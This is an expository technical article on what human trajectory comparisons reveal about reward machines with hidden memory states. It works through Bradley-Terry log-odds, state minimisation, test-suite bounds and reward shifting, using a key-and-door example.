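# Identifying reward models with hidden memory states from trajectory comparisons

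## Reward machines and what a trajectory comparison reveals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and training favours behaviour that collects a large total. A good reward function is hard to write by hand for most real tasks, so researchers often learn one from people's judgments. A common method is to show a person two trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and ask which is better. A reward function fitted to these answers is called a reward model. People find such comparisons easier than giving exact scores, which is one reason Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, want to learn from them.

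Most reward models are Markovian, meaning that the reward for each step depends only on the current situation and action. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) doubt that people judge this way, since someone watching a clip remembers the earlier part while judging the later part. They therefore add a hidden state to the reward model, which changes as the trajectory unfolds. This state can represent either a fact about the world that the person notices but the recorded data omit, such as the agent now holding a key, or something in the person, such as a mood, a wish to see things done in a certain order, or a bias in how they combine impressions. The learner sees only the trajectories and the person's judgments of them, which leaves open how much of the hidden state it can recover.

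### Rewards with a finite memory

If the memory can take only finitely many values, the reward function is a reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea. A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of memory states;
- a start state;
- a finite set of labels, where a label is the event the machine reads at one step, such as "picked up the key";
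- a transition rule, which gives the next memory state from the current memory state and the label;
- a reward rule, which gives a number from the current memory state and the label.

The machine begins in the start state u₀. At step t it reads the label aₜ, gives the reward r(uₜ₋₁, aₜ) and moves to uₜ = δ(uₜ₋₁, aₜ), where r is the reward rule and δ the transition rule. The return of a label sequence w, written G(w), is the sum of the rewards along it. All rewards count equally here unless the text says otherwise, though some of the literature discounts later ones.

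A separate rule, the labelling function, turns what happens in the environment into labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, stress that real sensors get labels wrong. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, try to learn the labelling function along with the machine. Both problems are separate from that of hidden memory states, so we assume here that the learner sees every label correctly and never sees a memory state.

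The standard example is an office errand in which an agent fetches coffee and then takes it to a desk. Parac and colleagues trace one run on a 12 by 9 grid. The agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, then walks two cells down to the office and earns a reward of 1. If it had skipped the coffee and walked down the same two cells, the last step would have looked the same but earned 0. The agent's position alone therefore can't determine the reward. A reward machine can track the missing information with one memory state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee".

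*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes which rewards a reward machine can express. A machine with one memory state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can also express any dependence on the past that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, which covers sequences, loops and conditions. It cannot express rewards that require unbounded counting. For example, if a door opens only for an agent that has picked up more red keys than blue ones, with no limit on either number, the machine would need infinitely many states.

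The number of states in the smallest machine for a task depends on the convention for assigning rewards. The definition above is what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. In automata theory it is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both the state and the input. *RM-VLM* (2026), a paper on building reward machines from natural-language task descriptions, instead attaches the reward to the pair of old and new states, as do Parac and colleagues. Under that convention, two labels that lead from one state to the same next state must give the same reward, so a machine may need extra states to reward them differently.

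### The key and the door

The running example is an agent that moves through a building with a left room, a right room and a door. Each room contains a key. Going through the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already picked up a key, and 0 otherwise. The designer has given the reward machine three memory states. Each cell below shows the next state and the reward.

| Memory state | nothing | left key | right key | door |
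|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | no key, 0 | key from the left room, 0 | key from the right room, 0 | no key, 0 |
| key from the left room | same state, 0 | same state, 0 | same state, 0 | same state, 1 |
| key from the right room | same state, 0 | same state, 0 | same state, 0 | same state, 1 |

The return of a trajectory is therefore the number of times the agent goes through the door after getting its first key. Early and colleagues use a similar test task, in which a treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has visited a key zone. The recorded state contains only the agent's coordinates.

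It takes one pair of trajectories to show that the memory is necessary. "Left key, door" has return 1. "Door, left key" has return 0. A rule without memory pays some fixed amount for each label, so it gives both trajectories the same total, whatever the amounts are. (One could avoid the trouble by recording the agent's pockets as part of the environment state. But that presumes someone already knew that keys matter.)

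### Why anyone wants the states

If a neural network correctly predicts the return of every trajectory, why identify the reward's hidden memory states?

One reason is that reward machines are easy to inspect. A person can see at once from the table above that a key is necessary, that one key is enough, and that nothing takes the key away. Recent work that has AI models write reward machines also aims for readability. *ARM-FM* (2025) instructs the model that checks each draft to require the fewest possible states and transitions.

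Reward machines also help with planning. The reward is Markovian in the pair of environment state and memory state, though not in the environment state alone, so an agent that tracks both can use ordinary reinforcement learning. It can also learn faster. The 2018 method of Toro Icarte and colleagues keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each memory state and updates all of them after every step, using the reward the machine would have given from each. An agent that reaches the office without coffee fails its task, but it still learns the way to the office for when it has coffee. The method provably converges to an optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table.

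A list of returns covers only the trajectories of one building. The machine works on labels, so it can be reused in any building with keys and a door, with the serious proviso that it must be correct for label sequences that the first building never produced.

People originally wrote reward machines by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued that a programmer has to code the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see the code. Shehab and colleagues answer that writing out every transition of a complex task is laborious and error-prone, so they prefer to infer the task's hidden stages from behaviour. When the reward comes from human judgments, there is often no code, and the rule, if there is one, is in someone's head.

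### From verdicts to returns

To learn anything from comparisons one needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual model, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, says that a person prefers trajectory w to trajectory w′ with probability

P(w preferred to w′) = σ(β(G(w) − G(w′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β measures how consistent the judge is. If "left key, door" has return 1 and "door" alone has return 0, a judge with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a judge with β = 3 about 95%. If the two returns are equal, the judge picks each trajectory half the time, whatever the value of β.

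Now suppose the same pair goes to the judge again and again. The share of verdicts for w settles down to the probability P, and P can be turned back into returns. Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), and σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the odds are

P/(1 − P) = exp(β(G(w) − G(w′))),

and taking logarithms gives

log(P/(1 − P)) = β(G(w) − G(w′)).

The left side is the log-odds, which the data supply. If β is known, dividing by β gives the difference in return. Comparing every other trajectory with any reference trajectory w₀ then determines every return up to one shared unknown, G(w₀). Adding 5 to all returns would not change their differences, so the comparison probabilities would stay the same. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine G only up to an additive constant.

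In the example with β = 1, "left key, door" beats "door" with log-odds 1, and "right key, door, door" beats "door" with log-odds 2. The model therefore predicts that "right key, door, door" beats "left key, door" with log-odds 2 − 1 = 1. If measured log-odds do not add up along such chains, no return function fits the judge under this kind of noise.

If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. Log-odds of 1 could come from a door with a reward of 1 and a judge with β = 1, or from a door with a reward of one half and a judge with β = 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same observation about reward weights in general, that multiplying the weights and the noise level by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. It removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one. Rescaling preserves ratios, so two passages through the door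 are worth twice as much as one in any unit.

The choice probabilities together determine the return function up to an additive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) established the result for trajectory comparisons, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates it in this form. It holds because the sigmoid is invertible, so each probability gives the difference in return between the two trajectories. Both papers assume Markovian rewards, but the log-odds step doesn't depend on how the returns were produced, so it also holds for a reward machine.

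Trajectory comparisons don't fully determine the rewards of single steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories leave a Markovian reward function undetermined in exactly two ways. First, transitions that the agent can never reach can have any reward. Second, we can assign a number Φ(s) to each environment state s, with the same value at all start states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. These additions cancel along a trajectory, except for a constant at the start. The counterpart for reward machines is reward shifting, which moves reward between steps without changing the totals compared.

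### Which trajectories, and what kind of judge

The comparisons must connect all the trajectories, but they need not cover every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition for a finite set of items. If each verdict is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other. With a noisy judge and unlimited repetition, each compared pair eventually has arrows both ways, so it is enough that a chain of compared pairs links any two trajectories. If the trajectories fall into groups with no chain between them, each group's scores have their own additive constant. Having several constants can cause problems, whereas a single constant shared by all trajectories is harmless. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) lists routine ways to settle a single constant, such as making all scores sum to zero.

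*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that arises when people compare only clips of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward of every step raises both returns equally, so it does not change the result of any comparison. But in a maze where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, the same change makes the reward +1, and the best plan is then never to leave. The comparisons cannot rule out this change because none of them pairs a short trajectory with a long one.

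Noise in the judge's verdicts can also help identify the reward, because a judge who never errs reveals only which return is larger. Knox and colleagues construct a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A faultless judge ranks the outcomes win, safe, loss in both cases. A noisy judge makes mistakes at different rates in the two cases, so the error rates can distinguish them. With β = 1, the judge would prefer "safe" to "win" about once in 60,000 verdicts when the win is 11 and once in 8,100 when it is 9. With β = 0.1, the figures are roughly 25% and 29%, which a few thousand verdicts could tell apart. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends heavily on β, which an assumption of unlimited comparisons ignores.

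It also hides the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact sigmoid shape. Lang and colleagues call the assumption false in practice and optimistic, and they add the condition that the judge sees the whole trajectory. If the key room is off camera, the verdicts reflect the judge's beliefs about what happened there and may leave more than a constant undetermined. This is a separate problem from hidden memory, where the learner cannot see the memory state.

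People may not judge clips by return. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. A clip of a car speeding smoothly towards a wall can have a higher return than one of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape, but regret favours the escape, as most viewers probably would. In their data from human judges, regret predicted preferences better than return did. This is a substantial objection to using return for short clips, but it has less force here because the two models agree when the environment is deterministic and both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the task. Complete runs through the building with the key and the door can meet all three conditions.

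### What "identifiable" means

A model is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that a project can collect enough comparisons, or that any algorithm will find the model.

Full identifiability is rare, so a weaker notion is more useful. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would generate, and their definition also applies to reward machines. A model is identifiable up to changes of kind X if two models generate the same data exactly when some change of kind X turns one into the other. Changes of kind X therefore never affect the data, while every other difference between models does. Comparisons identify the return function up to an additive constant if β is known, and up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor if it is not.

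Lang and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all returns never changes which policy is best. The ambiguity left by trajectory comparisons therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment, but reading the memory states requires identifying more of the model.

### Two questions

Recovering a reward machine from comparisons involves two steps that are best treated separately. The first is to identify which returns the comparisons determine, and the second is to find which machines produce those returns.

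The log-odds argument answers the first question, provided that the noise has a known form, the comparisons are linked, the judge sees everything, and there are enough verdicts. Poor data or a wrong model of the judge causes errors at this stage. The second question is which machines could produce a given complete and exact list of returns. It does not involve human judgment, and it belongs to automata theory if the memory follows a fixed rule, or to the theory of hidden Markov models if the memory changes at random. The same question arises with other kinds of data. Shehab and colleagues learn from an agent's behaviour instead of comparisons, and they find that several machines can explain the same behaviour, some of them differing only in how the states are numbered.

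The machine affects the verdicts only through the returns. Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle that whatever an intermediate quantity leaves ambiguous stays ambiguous in anything computed from it. So if two machines have the same return function, no number of comparisons of complete trajectories will tell them apart, even with a better judge. The example includes such a case, because the room the key came from never affects any reward.

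## Renaming states and merging those that behave alike

Suppose the conditions for learning are as good as they can be. The memory follows a fixed rule, the environment can produce every sequence of labels, and people compare trajectories of any length, including a trajectory with its own first part. Write xa for the history x followed by the label a. The trajectories xa and x earn the same rewards except for the last one, so

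R(xa) = G(xa) − G(x)

is the reward of the last step alone. Comparing "left key, door" with "left key", for example, gives the value of one passage through the door. The additive constant that comparisons leave open cancels in the subtraction. (If people see only finished runs, the subtraction is often impossible and the comparisons reveal less.)

The learner now has the reward for every step after every history, but it still hasn't observed any memory states. According to automata theory, these rewards determine everything about the machine except the names of its states, any states that no history reaches, and any splitting of one state into several that behave alike.

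### Histories with the same future

Two histories x and y are equivalent, written x ~ y, if every continuation earns the same rewards after x as after y, that is, if R(xv) = R(yv) for every non-empty continuation v. This equation compares only the last reward along v, but requiring it for every v also covers the earlier rewards, since they are the last rewards of shorter continuations. *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* (van Heerdt, 2014) uses this definition for Mealy machines in general.

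In the building with the key and the door, "left key" and "right key" are equivalent, because after either one, every passage through the door gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. "Left key" is not equivalent to the empty history, because "door" gives 1 after "left key" and 0 after the empty history. "Door" is equivalent to the empty history, because trying the door without a key changes nothing. Every history belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether it contains a key.

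The definition doesn't refer to memory states, so comparisons alone are enough to check it. Two histories x and y are equivalent exactly when, for every continuation v, the log-odds of xv against x equal the log-odds of yv against y. An unknown β doesn't change which log-odds are equal, so the equivalence classes are identifiable even when the unit of reward is not.

### Why the classes are the states

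The classes of equivalent histories can serve as the memory states of a machine, and no machine with the same rewards has fewer states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved this in the late 1950s for automata that only accept or reject a sequence. Van Heerdt works through the version for Mealy machines, which covers reward machines.

Adding the same label to two equivalent histories keeps them equivalent. If x ~ y, then xa ~ ya for every label a, because continuing xa with v is the same as continuing x with av, and the rewards along av are the same after x as after y.

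We can now build a machine whose states are the classes. Let [x] be the class of x and ε the empty history. The start state is [ε]. In state [x], the label a gives reward R(xa) and leads to [xa]. These rules don't depend on which history represents the class. If y is another member of [x], then R(ya) = R(xa) by the definition of equivalence, and [ya] = [xa] by the previous paragraph. By induction on the length of x, the machine is in state [x] after any history x, so it gives the correct reward at every step.

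Let M be any other machine that gives the same rewards after every history. If two histories lead M to the same memory state, then M gives the same rewards from there on, so the histories are equivalent. All histories that reach a given state of M therefore belong to one class, and we map the state to that class. This map sends M's start state to [ε] and preserves transitions and rewards. Every class has a state mapped to it, because the class contains some history and M is in some state after that history. Deleting M's unreachable states and merging all states that map to the same class therefore turns M into the machine of classes, so M has at least as many states as there are classes.

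If M has exactly as many states as there are classes, the map pairs them one to one. M then has no states to delete or merge, and it is the machine of classes with its states renamed. Any two minimal machines with the same rewards are therefore renamings of each other.

*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) describes merging in terms of histories. Any machine groups histories by the state they lead to, and a machine with more states than necessary splits some of the minimal machine's groups into smaller ones. For example, the designer's three-state machine for the building separates histories whose first key came from the left room from those whose first key came from the right, although both belong to the group "has a key" in the minimal machine.

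van Heerdt, building on work by Rudolf Kalman, describes minimality without mentioning classes. A machine is minimal exactly when some history reaches each state and some continuation separates each pair of states. So there are only two kinds of waste to look for in a hand-written reward machine. The designer may have added a state such as "key lost" that no transition leads to, or may have given two names to one way of behaving.

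A reward has finite memory exactly when the number of classes is finite. In the earlier example, a door opens only for an agent with more red keys than blue ones. If one agent has three more red keys than blue and another has five more, their histories are inequivalent, because after each picks up four more blue keys, the door opens only for the second agent. The same argument separates any two different positive surpluses, so there are infinitely many classes and no reward machine can express the rule.

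Renaming states is harmless, but a convention can make the names unique. From the start state, we follow the labels in a fixed order and number each state when it first appears. Two minimal machines with the same rewards then have identical tables. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) points out that comparing minimal accept-or-reject automata similarly determines whether they accept the same sequences. Two teams that learned reward machines from the same person could use this method to check whether their machines are equivalent.

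### Merging the two key states

Given a machine's table, an algorithm called partition refinement finds the states to merge. It begins with groups that are too large and splits them:

1. Put two states in the same group if they pay the same reward for every label.
2. Split a group whenever some label takes two of its members to different groups.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round splits nothing, then merge each group into one state.

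After k rounds, counting step 1 as the first, two states are in the same group exactly when they give the same rewards on all continuations of up to k labels. To match on k + 1 labels, they must give the same reward for each possible next label and then move to states that match on k labels. The next round checks this.

In the designer's machine, the state "no key" pays 0 for "door", while the two key states pay 1. All three states pay 0 for every other label. The first round therefore gives two groups, one with "no key" alone and one with both key states. In the second round, every label leaves each key state where it is, so no label takes them to different groups. The algorithm stops and merges them:

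| Memory state | nothing | left key | right key | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | no key, 0 | has key, 0 | has key, 0 | no key, 0 |
| has key | has key, 0 | has key, 0 | has key, 0 | has key, 1 |

The two key states would no longer merge if the right key snapped in the lock after one use, so that "door" gave a reward of 1 and took the agent from "key from the right room" back to "no key". The first round would give the same two groups as before. The second round would split the key states, because "door" leads from the left-key state to a state in the same group but from the right-key state to a state in the other group. The continuation "door, door" would give rewards of 1 and 1 after the left key, but 1 and 0 after the right. A memory can therefore be recovered even if it doesn't affect the next reward, as long as it affects a later one.

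The algorithm can safely stop at the first round without a split. Each round depends only on the groups it starts from, so if one round changes nothing, no later round will either. Minimising a known machine is also fast, so it is not the hard part of the problem. For a machine with n states and m transitions, *Minimal Separating Sequences for All Pairs of States* gives a running time of O(mn), which includes finding a shortest separating continuation for every pair of inequivalent states, and presents an improved version that takes O(m log n).

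### How long a continuation has to be

Equivalence is defined over infinitely many continuations, but for a machine with n states it is enough to check the short ones. If the machine has inequivalent states, the first round of refinement produces at least two groups, because if it left only one, no later round could split it. Each later round either adds at least one group or is the last. There can't be more than n groups, so the grouping is final after n − 1 rounds. Two inequivalent states therefore differ on some continuation of at most n − 1 labels. The snapping key reaches this limit, since it has three states and two of them differ only on continuations of two or more labels.

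*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* gives the limit for accept-or-reject automata as n − 2. The empty continuation already divides their states into accepting and rejecting ones, which saves a round.

The same argument applies to two machines, with n₁ and n₂ states, if we treat them as one machine with n₁ + n₂ states. If their start states are inequivalent, the machines differ on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 labels. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) quote a bound of this form for accept-or-reject automata and use it to show that their learning method eventually encounters any mistake in its current machine.

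For the building's three-state and two-state machines, the length limit is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 labels. With four possible labels, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 sequences within that limit. If the two machines give the same returns on all 340, they also give the same returns on every longer sequence.

### Moore's thought experiments

In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (thought experiments), Edward Moore asked in 1956 what someone could learn about a machine without opening it. An experimenter feeds inputs into a machine with finitely many internal states and records the outputs. Moore attached the outputs to states instead of transitions, but according to Lee and Yannakakis in *Conformance Testing*, this difference does not affect the theory.

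Moore proved the limit of n − 1 inputs for separating two states. He also proved that if inputs can take a machine from any state to any other, all the machines that no experiment can tell apart from it share a unique smallest form. He showed that if the experimenter knows the machine's table but not its current state, and no two states are equivalent, n(n − 1)/2 inputs are enough to find out which state it ends up in. Anatoly Karatsuba lowered this figure to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 in 1957 and showed that it can't go any lower.

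It can be impossible to determine which state a machine started in, even when every pair of states is distinguishable. Suppose a machine has three states and two inputs. Input a gives one output in state 1 and another in states 2 and 3, but it sends states 2 and 3 to the same state. Input b gives one output in state 3 and another in states 1 and 2, but it sends states 1 and 2 to the same state. Each pair of states has an input that separates it, but if a comes first, we can no longer tell whether the machine started in state 2 or 3, and if b comes first, we can no longer tell whether it started in state 1 or 2.

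Trajectory comparisons mostly avoid this problem. Every complete trajectory begins in the start state, so the learner can repeat a history and try a different continuation. Engineers call this a reliable reset. But the problem returns if people judge clips cut from the middle of a run, because the memory state at the start of the clip is unknown.

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can single out a machine from all possible machines, and a reset does not help. Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse (2024) explain in *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* that if the longest test has N inputs, another machine may behave the same for N inputs and differently afterwards. A person might agree with the two-state machine on every trajectory of up to 50 labels and then start to count each passage double. By the limit above, such a person would need at least 50 memory states. A bound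 on the number of states therefore makes the task finite, and Lee and Yannakakis list such a bound among the standard assumptions.

With a bound on the number of memory states, a finite set of tests can identify a machine. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found how to test whether an unknown machine matches a known one. The tester goes to each state of the known machine, applies each label, and then adds continuations that check where the label led. In the two-state machine, the empty history reaches "no key", "left key" reaches "has key", and "door" separates the two. Two states and four labels give eight test sequences, such as "right key, door" and "left key, nothing, door". If a person's rewards match the machine's at every step of all eight sequences, and the person has at most two memory states, then the person's machine is the two-state one, except perhaps for the names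 of its states.

The person for whom the right key snaps passes all eight tests because they don't include "right key, door, door", the sequence that would expose the difference. The tests assumed two memory states, but that person has three. To allow for one extra state, the tester inserts one more arbitrary label before the final "door". This makes 32 sequences, including the one that exposes the snapping key. Each further state multiplies the number of sequences by four, so allowing for ten extra states takes more than eight million.

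Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Moore's example was a combination lock, which opens only after one exact series of inputs and otherwise behaves like a lock that never opens. It would be just as hard to discover that a person gives a bonus only for one particular series of ten events, because four labels allow about a million such series.

Vaandrager and colleagues doubt that a tester can usually justify a small bound, since every additional yes-or-no variable may double the number of states. The same doubt reasonably applies to people, who can easily remember ten facts about a clip. Vaandrager and colleagues instead assume that any unexpected state lies within a few inputs of some familiar scenario, and they show that several standard sets of tests, including the kind just described, already work under this assumption. In the building, the 32 sequences cover every machine whose states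 all lie within one label of the empty history or of "left key". Such a machine can have up to nine states. The evidence that the assumption is realistic comes from models of network protocols such as TLS and SSH, and whether it suits human judges is an open question.

### Two memories that lead to the same judgments

More data can overcome all of these difficulties except equivalence. For any finite machine a person has in mind, a long enough list of returns rules out every inequivalent machine of the same size or smaller.

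Suppose someone judging the clips remembers which of two rooms the key came from, but values every later event the same way in either case. Their verdicts then have the same probabilities as those of a person who remembers only that the agent has a key. If you start with odds of three to one that the judge keeps the two memories apart, your odds should be exactly the same after a million comparisons. Murjani (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proves the corresponding result for environments with a finite memory, showing that the odds between observationally equivalent models never change.

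The minimal machine therefore describes the person's judgments, not their memory. Its two states are enough to account for every verdict, but different evidence, such as an interview, might reveal that the person has more than two memories.

Merging equivalent memory states loses nothing when training an agent on the same task. Xu and colleagues prove that such states have the same optimal values for every situation and action. So when their algorithm replaces one guess at the reward machine with another, it carries over what the agent has learned in any state that has an equivalent in the new machine.

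Using the machine for a new task is riskier, because states are equivalent only relative to a set of labels. Suppose the building's owner adds a hook in the left room, and people now approve when the agent hangs the left key on it and disapprove when it hangs up the right one. The continuation "hang up key" now separates the two key states, which the old two-state machine cannot distinguish. A person who remembered the room can judge the new clips immediately, but the learner needs new comparisons that include the hook before it can split the state again.

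## Comparing only totals hides when reward is paid

We identified the rewards of single steps by comparing a trajectory with its own first part, but people often judge only finished runs, such as a completed game or a robot's completed errand. Unlimited comparisons of finished runs still determine every run's total reward up to a shared constant, but they may not determine the steps on which the reward arrived. Some memory states affect only when reward arrives, so these comparisons can't reveal them.

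### Moving reward along a run

Give each memory state u of a reward machine a number Φ(u), and change the rewards to

r′(u, a) = r(u, a) + Φ(δ(u, a)) − Φ(u).

Suppose a run w takes the machine through the states u₀, u₁, …, uₙ. The number Φ(u₁) enters the total with a plus sign when the machine arrives in u₁ and with a minus sign when it leaves. The same happens at every later state except the last, so

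G′(w) = G(w) + Φ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀).

Every run starts in u₀, so Φ(u₀) adds the same constant to every return and doesn't affect comparisons. Φ(uₙ) can affect a comparison only if some of the compared runs finish in states with different values of Φ. If they all finish with the same value, this change, called reward shifting, gives a new machine that produces the same comparisons as the old one.

Suppose people compare only runs that finish with the label "end", which can follow any history. These runs all finish in the same state, and we set Φ to 0 for that state. Any choice of Φ for the other states then leaves the comparisons unchanged.

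In the building with the key and the door, shifting the two-state machine gives a whole family of machines, one for each number c:

| Memory state | nothing | left or right key | door | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | no key, 0 | has key, c | no key, 0 | finished, 0 |
| has key | has key, 0 | has key, 0 | has key, 1 | finished, −c |

The original machine has c = 0. With c = 1, the machine gives a reward of 1 for the first key and subtracts 1 at the end. The totals are the same for every c. The reward for using the door with a key is 1 in all of these machines, because that step starts and ends in "has key", and a shift can't change the total around a loop. So the ambiguity here is a single number, c. In a machine with n states it is n − 1 numbers, besides the additive constant.

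### A reward that is owed

Shifting changed the rewards in that table but left both memory states in place. In other machines it removes a state altogether.

Suppose an agent collects cans, and its labels are "pickup" and "move". A prompt machine has one memory state and pays 1 at each pickup. A delayed machine pays one step later, so it has to remember the debt:

| Memory state | pickup | move |
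|---|---|---|
| nothing owed (start) | 1 is owed, 0 | nothing owed, 0 |
| 1 is owed | 1 is owed, 1 | nothing owed, 1 |

On "pickup, pickup, move", the prompt machine gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and the delayed machine gives 0, 1, 1, so both totals are 2. The totals agree on every run whose last step isn't a pickup. They differ on "move, pickup", where the prompt machine has given a reward of 1 and the delayed machine hasn't given it yet. If every run ends with an "end" step, and the delayed machine gives any outstanding reward at that step, the totals always agree because a pickup is never the last step.

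With access to the reward of each step, a learner would need both of the delayed machine's states, because "move" pays 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Now shift the rewards with Φ = 1 for "1 is owed" and Φ = 0 for "nothing owed":

| Memory state | pickup | move |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed (start) | 1 is owed, 1 | nothing owed, 0 |
| 1 is owed | 1 is owed, 1 | nothing owed, 0 |

The two rows are identical, so ordinary partition refinement merges them and produces the prompt machine. One kind of viewer is pleased as soon as the agent grabs the can, while another first waits a moment to see that the agent hasn't dropped it. If they differ in no other way, their verdicts on closed runs have the same probabilities.

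Shifting can also add memory states to a machine. If Φ is an arbitrary function of the last ten labels, the shifted prompt machine can need more than a thousand memory states, yet it gives every closed run the same total as before. So there is no upper limit to the memory of a machine that fits the comparisons, and finding a large machine that fits them is no evidence that the judge has a large memory.

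### Which histories merge

We can derive the new rule for merging histories directly. If x and y lead a machine to the same memory state, any continuation z earns the same rewards after both. The difference G(xz) − G(yz) is then whatever x and y had earned before, and it doesn't depend on z. So we call two histories equivalent for closed runs if

G(xz) − G(yz) is the same number for every continuation z that closes the run.

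This equivalence is weaker than the one that applies when people can judge a history as it stands. In that case the empty continuation also counts, so the constant must equal G(x) − G(y), and the rewards after x and y must match step by step. Without the empty continuation, the constant can take any value, and the reward that makes up the difference can arrive at any time, as long as the totals differ by the same amount on every future.

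Comparisons test the rule directly. Requiring the same difference for two continuations z and z′ means that G(xz) − G(yz) = G(xz′) − G(yz′), and moving terms across gives

G(xz) − G(xz′) = G(yz) − G(yz′).

Multiplying both sides by β turns the left side into the log-odds of xz against xz′ and the right side into the log-odds of yz against yz′. The test therefore needs two comparisons between four closed runs. Fixing z′ as "end" alone and varying z is enough.

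With β = 1, the continuation "door, end" beats "end" with log-odds 1 after the history "left key", but the two tie after the empty history. The two histories are therefore not equivalent, and they need separate memory states to record whether the agent has a key. In the can example, "pickup, end" beats "end" with log-odds 1 whether or not there was an earlier pickup. The log-odds for every other pair of continuations are also unaffected by an earlier pickup, so one state is enough.

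If the smallest machine has n states, any two inequivalent histories disagree on some continuation of at most n − 1 labels followed by "end", so longer continuations aren't needed to tell them apart. This follows from Moore's bound once the rewards are put in a standard position, using a technique from speech recognition.

### Push the weights, then minimise

A speech recogniser of the 1990s stored its candidate sentences in a weighted automaton, a machine whose transitions carry weights that add up along a path. Only the total weight of a sentence mattered, and the automata were huge, so engineers wanted to merge as many states as possible. In *Weighted Automata in Text and Speech Processing* (1996), Mohri, Pereira and Riley noted that treating each pair of label and weight as a single symbol and minimising as usual misses some merges. Two states may have the same weights at different places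 along their paths, so engineers have to move the weights before minimising.

Mohri, in *Transducers in Language and Speech*, gave the full method in 1997 for deterministic automata, in which state and label fix the next state. For each state q, let d(q) be the smallest total cost of getting from q to the end. Pushing replaces the cost of each transition by

cost + d(next state) − d(q),

which is a reward shift with Φ = d. It moves costs as far forward as they will go. After pushing, ordinary minimisation finds every possible merge. Mohri's worked example has eight states, and minimisation alone can't remove any of them, but after pushing it leaves six. A real automaton for the question "Which flights leave Detroit and arrive at Saint-Petersburg around nine am?" shrank from 38 states to 25.

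The smallest cost is only one way to choose the standard position. Hanneforth, Maletti and Quernheim (2018), in *Pushing for Weighted Tree Automata*, instead pick one way of finishing for each group of states, which they call a sign of life, and measure every state in the group by it. States that might merge must share the same sign of life, or pushing can leave them looking different. For a reward machine whose runs all close with "end", that label is the natural choice. We set Φ(u) = r(u, end), and the pushed reward becomes

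r*(u, a) = r(u, a) + r(δ(u, a), end) − r(u, end).

Pushing gives each step a reward equal to the change it makes in the total the run would have if it ended immediately. The label "end" then has a reward of 0. In the table with the unknown c, pushing gives the first key a reward of c − c = 0, so every machine in the family becomes the one with c = 0.

After a machine has read the history x, its pushed reward for the next label a is G(xa end) − G(x end), which depends only on the totals of closed runs. Two machines that agree on all comparisons of closed runs therefore have the same pushed reward for every step after every history. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, they are the same machine after pushing and minimising, except for the names of the states. Before pushing, any two minimal machines for the same comparisons therefore differ only by renaming and shifting.

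We adapted the proof to reward machines ourselves. Mohri proved the theorem for automata whose weights add along a path. His version also requires that equivalent histories can finish in the same ways, which is always true when "end" can follow anything. Hanneforth and colleagues call the result well known and extend the technique from sequences to trees. Their equivalent states differ by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, because their weights multiply along a path. Taking exponentials of the returns converts the additive version into the multiplicative one.

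Pushing works because any weight that is added can be subtracted again. Hanneforth and colleagues, citing Jason Eisner's 2003 work on the same problem, point out that minimisation becomes NP-hard for some simple kinds of weight that lack this property, which means that no fast general method is known. Rewards are ordinary real numbers, so this difficulty doesn't arise. The push is still needed, because merging states without it may not produce the smallest automaton with the same totals. Lombardy and Sakarovitch (2022), in *Morphisms and Minimisation of Weighted Automata*, study merging with the weights left where they are, which gives only the smallest version of the original automaton. Under this method, the delayed machine for cans would keep its second state.

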